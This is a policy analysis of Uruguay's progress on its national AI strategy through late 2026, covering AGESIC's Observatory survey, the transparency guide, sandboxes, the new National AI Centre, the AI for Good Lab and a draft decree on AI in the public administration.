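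According to the OECD's *Public Sector Artificial Intelligence Observatory* (2025), AGESIC's *Observatorio de Inteligencia Artificial* monitors progress on the AI and data strategies. Its contents list in April 2025 included AI uses, meeting reports, guidance and international indexes, but no progress report on either strategy. The Observatory's main material is AGESIC's survey of AI in public bodies, *Relevamiento de casos de uso de aplicación de inteligencia artificial*, which predates the AI strategy.

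| Promise | State by December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | No public evidence found | None |
| Public monitoring tool, six-monthly reports | Observatory credited with monitoring; no six-monthly report found | OECD |
| Governance model | Sandbox committee created; no evidence found of wider supervisory powers | Presidencia de Uruguay |
| Observatory | Online, with a first survey of AI uses | AGESIC |
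| Purchasing policy | No public evidence found | None |
| Public-sector adoption plan | A 2024 survey could serve as a starting point; no plan found | AGESIC |
| Training plan for state employees | No public evidence found | None |
| Sandboxes | Rules in force; no evidence found of an approved sandbox | Presidencia de Uruguay |

According to the OECD entry on the AI strategy, last updated in August 2025, the strategy has been evaluated, but the results are not public. The strategy was less than nine months old then, so the evaluation can hardly have covered much of its implementation.

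Uruguay already has a public tracker of the kind the AI strategy promised, but for its open government plan. Each of the 41 commitments in the 2025–2029 plan has a responsible institution and a person who reports on progress, and anyone can download the data. The Grupo de Trabajo de Gobierno Abierto's *Informe de Inicio de Implementación del Sexto Plan de Acción Nacional* (2026) gives a progress percentage for each commitment at 31 March 2026. Twenty showed some progress and 21 were at zero. A similar table for the AI strategy would settle most of the questions above. None of the 41 commitments mentions AI in its title, although some of the plan's 240 targets may involve it.

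### What changed under Orsi

President Yamandú Orsi's government took office in March 2025 and kept the strategy. Uruguay's national contact point added it to the OECD's database as current policy that July.

Orsi appointed Daniel Mordecki as AGESIC's executive director on 6 March 2025 and accepted his resignation on 23 December (Presidencia de la República, 2025), three weeks after the sandbox decree. There is no evidence that the change of director slowed the Roadmap, though it could have.

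The government has put more visible effort into new institutions and attracting business. At an event in New York on 22 September 2026, covered in la diaria's *Orsi participó en evento sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026), President Orsi suggested promoting Uruguay as a trustworthy regional hub for developing, testing and scaling AI, and said the government wanted regulation that protected rights. Ámbito's *Uruguay como hub regional de inteligencia artificial, la propuesta de Yamandú Orsi* quotes him as rejecting a choice between innovation and regulation. That is a reasonable position, but he was still describing regulation as a future step more than two years after AGESIC sent Parliament its recommendations.

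*Uruguay a la vanguardia de una gobernanza ética de la IA* (Balsa, 2026) reports that Uruguay launched a business council on AI ethics in May 2026, backed by UNESCO. Such a council can spread good practice among its members, but it cannot replace rules that also apply to companies that don't join.

### The Observatory's survey

AGESIC and the unit responsible for access to public information created the Observatory under the 2021–2024 open government plan. Between December 2023 and May 2024 they sent a form to contacts at 60 public bodies. Only 22 had replied by 30 June. Thirteen of them reported a total of 27 AI systems or projects, and nine reported none.

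Eight of the 27 cases were in operation, and the other 19 were in development, being introduced, on trial or discontinued. Ceibal, which runs the public programme for technology in education, had eight of the 27, the state insurer BSE had four and AGESIC had three. Machine learning was the most common technique, used in 13 cases, followed by language processing in ten. Seven cases used generative AI.

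The low response rate matters more than any of these totals. The 22 bodies that replied do not include the interior ministry, which runs the police, or the social development ministry and the social security bank BPS, which handle benefits. The survey therefore doesn't show whether AI is used in some of the places where an automated decision could most affect a person's liberty or income.

The form was also meant for cases with an identified problem to solve and a place in the body's strategic plan, so an employee's use of a commercial chatbot to draft letters would probably not appear. Public bodies that want to know how much AI they use would have to ask their staff separately.

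A person takes part in the final decision in 18 of the 27 cases, usually with the system's output as one input, and nobody does in the other nine. The summary does not identify these nine, though the Observatory has an entry for every case. They could range from a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, which needs no official to approve each reply, to a system that rejects applications, which could fall under article 16 of the data protection law.

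Public bodies reported difficulties including poor or inconsistent data, too few staff, inadequate infrastructure and resistance to change. Some also mentioned badly specified requirements. IT staff had worked on all 27 cases, and subject specialists on 22 of them.

### The transparency guide

The open government commitment also produced the 2024 guide on algorithmic transparency. In it, AGESIC asks public bodies to report every AI project to the Observatory, whatever its stage. They should describe the problem, the technology, the types of training data, the partners involved, the main difficulties and whether a person takes part in the final decision. AGESIC also recommends publishing a shorter description on their own websites, so that people can learn about a system without filing a request.

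This is a good basic record, but it would be more useful with results. The required items do not include error rates, differences between groups of people, complaints or cost, so a reader can learn that a system exists and what it is for, but not whether it works.

The guide also treats publishing a description on a website as a way for bodies to meet their duty under the data protection law to explain automated profiling. The minimum description covers the project's name and unit, the problem it addresses, the process it supports, the technology and the people affected. It omits the assessment criteria, which the law requires, so a body that published only the minimum could follow the guide without complying with the law.

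### Sandboxes after the decree

The December 2025 decree made sandboxes possible, but applicants needed more detail from the technical committee to apply with confidence. The committee had 120 days from the decree's approval, until 1 April 2026, to publish criteria for creating and monitoring sandboxes, along with rules on participants' conduct and accountability. There is no public evidence that it met this deadline or that AGESIC has approved a sandbox.

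Some of the decree's conditions would help people affected by a test. Applicants must set out how they would compensate anyone harmed, and projects must be public unless an exception in the law on access to information applies. The organisers must also settle intellectual property questions before a sandbox begins, which gives authors some protection if a test uses their work.

### The National AI Centre

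The largest new commitment is the National AI Centre, also called Instituto Vidart, as Caras y Caretas' *Uruguay crea Centro de Inteligencia Artificial para impulsar la innovación* reports. It will start with a $10 million loan from the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) for four and a half years, according to la diaria's *Uruguay lanza Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). That is about $2.2 million a year. The Centre is to develop uses of AI in health, agriculture and education.

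The Centre's executive director, Diego Garagorry, said before the launch that it would begin work in September and promote research with an impact on companies and the public sector (Larronda, 2026, *Destinan US$ 10 millones al Centro Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*). He compares it to the Institut Pasteur, the network of biomedical research institutes with a branch in Montevideo. The Centre also aims to develop specialised language models for Uruguay (Barrios, 2026, *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar “conocimiento profundo”*).

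This fits the AI strategy well, but the Centre has only $2.2 million a year for everything, including salaries. That is enough to adapt an existing open model to Uruguayan law or medical Spanish, but not to train a leading general-purpose model from scratch. The Centre had been open for about three months by December 2026, so it is too early to judge its research.

### The AI for Good Lab

The government and Microsoft run a smaller initiative, the AI for Good Lab, which builds AI tools for public bodies. *Gobierno uruguayo desarrolla ocho proyectos de inteligencia artificial para mejorar procesos* (Barrios, 2026) reports that the Lab had finished three projects by October 2026 and was working on five more. The eight include tools for detecting pests, processing documents and handling administrative procedures.

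Cardozo's *Uruguay apuesta a la inteligencia artificial para mejorar la eficiencia del Estado* reports that the Lab costs $400,000 a year and is meant to complete 16 projects in that time. It operates through LATU, Uruguay's technological laboratory, and cloud credits, which are prepaid use of a provider's computers, cover part of the funding. At the planned pace, each project would cost $25,000 on average. That is cheap for software a public body will rely on, and probably leaves little for maintenance after launch.

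One of the first eight projects automates tender documents at the state electricity company UTE, and another processes applications at AGESIC. These are sensible first projects because staff can compare a document with the original and correct mistakes. The case for the Lab would be stronger if it published each finished tool's time savings and error rate.

### The draft decree on AI in the state

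In late November 2026, the press reported on a draft decree about AI in the public administration. Public bodies would have to tell people when they use AI, according to Caras y Caretas' *El Estado deberá decir cuándo usa inteligencia artificial*. Magni (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Orsi firmará decreto para regular uso de la inteligencia artificial*, that AGESIC would open channels for queries and complaints.

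According to Magni's headline, Orsi would sign the decree. A day later, la diaria's *Agesic prepara reglas para el uso de inteligencia artificial en el Estado* (2026) described the rules as a proposal that AGESIC was still drafting and planned to send to the executive. The decree was therefore not in force on 25 November, and there is no public evidence that Orsi had signed it by early December.

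The duty to disclose would be a real improvement. An applicant rejected by the hypothetical ministry that screens benefit applications might not suspect that software had played any part. With a notice, the applicant would know to ask for the criteria and could use the rights that the data protection law already provides. A complaint to AGESIC would be simpler than going to court, but the draft's value would depend on whether AGESIC could make the ministry reconsider.

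It is less clear which parts of the state the decree covers. The president can give instructions to ministries, but autonomous bodies, state companies and departmental governments have separate constitutional standing. By direct count, only seven of the 27 cases in the 2024 survey belonged to the central administration. If the decree covered only that part of the state, it would miss the other 20, including those at BSE and Ceibal.

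Exclusions for the police and armed forces would also matter, because the data protection law already leaves out many of their databases. The government can discipline its own officials without an AI law, but it would normally need a statute to fine private suppliers. A requirement to stop using an undisclosed system might work better than discipline or fines.

### Slow rules and foreign suppliers

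Two years after the AI strategy was approved, the rules on the state's own use of AI are still a draft. Even if Orsi signs them, private banks, insurers and employers will have no new duties when they use AI for their own purposes.

The government can reply that it makes sense to begin with the state, where it can act by decree and learn from the results before asking Parliament for a wider law. That is a fair reason to start there, but it doesn't explain why the state's own rules took so long. Existing law also covers some private uses, including automated credit decisions.

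A related worry is dependence on foreign companies. A column by da Rocha (2026) in *Inteligencia artificial* is headlined with a call to regulate "before depending". He begins with what he describes as the usual promise, that Uruguay must adopt the technology, train workers and support companies.

The worry has some basis. Microsoft is the state's partner in the Lab, and AGESIC has tested access to public services through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, owned by the American company Meta. Prepaid credits make a provider's cloud cheap at first, but by the time they run out, a public body may find it expensive to move its system elsewhere.

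The case for foreign suppliers is practical, since a country of about 3.5 million people cannot build everything itself and many Uruguayans already use WhatsApp. The state can limit the risk by keeping other ways to reach each service and requiring suppliers to hand over data in a form that another company can use. Those conditions belong in the missing purchasing policy, which makes the need for one more urgent.

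### Money and supervision

The Centre and the Lab together cost about $2.6 million a year, or less than a dollar per inhabitant. Universities, state companies and AGESIC also spend on AI from their own budgets. AGESIC runs an IDB investment programme as well, and the bank's board approved its credit line in June 2024, according to Presidencia de la República. But nobody outside the government can add up the total or compare it with the 70 actions. A small budget would be easier to defend if the government published it and said which actions it would pay for first.

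The draft decree would strengthen the older objection that AGESIC both promotes and oversees AI. In the 2024 survey, the agency had two AI systems in operation and a third in development, and it is a client of the Lab. Under the decree, it would receive complaints about the state's use of AI, which could include complaints about its own systems.

There is a good argument for having a single, well-known place to complain, and AGESIC has the technical staff to understand the problems people report. The simplest remedy would be to keep it as that place but pass any complaint about AGESIC itself to another body, such as the national human rights institution. The URCDP could handle some cases involving personal data, but it is part of AGESIC.

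### Workers and authors

Workers and authors have received less attention than companies and public bodies. There is no public evidence that the state has completed the studies it promised on employment and intellectual property. The government has so far offered a process to authors who want control over how their works are used, but it has not decided whether they will have that control.

In its defence, copyright and labour are both difficult for a small country to settle alone. Foreign companies train most of the AI models involved, and strict copyright rules could also burden local researchers. Uruguay has more control over labour, though. The government could require public bodies to consult their employees before introducing an AI system, without waiting for a study.

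### The regional ranking

Supporters of the government's approach can point to Uruguay's third place, behind Chile and Brazil, in the 2025 Latin American AI Index. Chile's national AI centre and ECLAC, the United Nations commission for the region, compile the index for 19 countries. It combines scores for the conditions that AI needs, such as infrastructure, data and skills; for research, development and adoption; and for governance.

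Third place is a good result for a country of Uruguay's size and supports the view that it started from a strong position, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the strategy is being carried out. Good internet connections and trained engineers raise Uruguay's score whether or not AGESIC publishes a Roadmap, and having a national strategy helps its governance score even if many of the strategy's actions have not begun.
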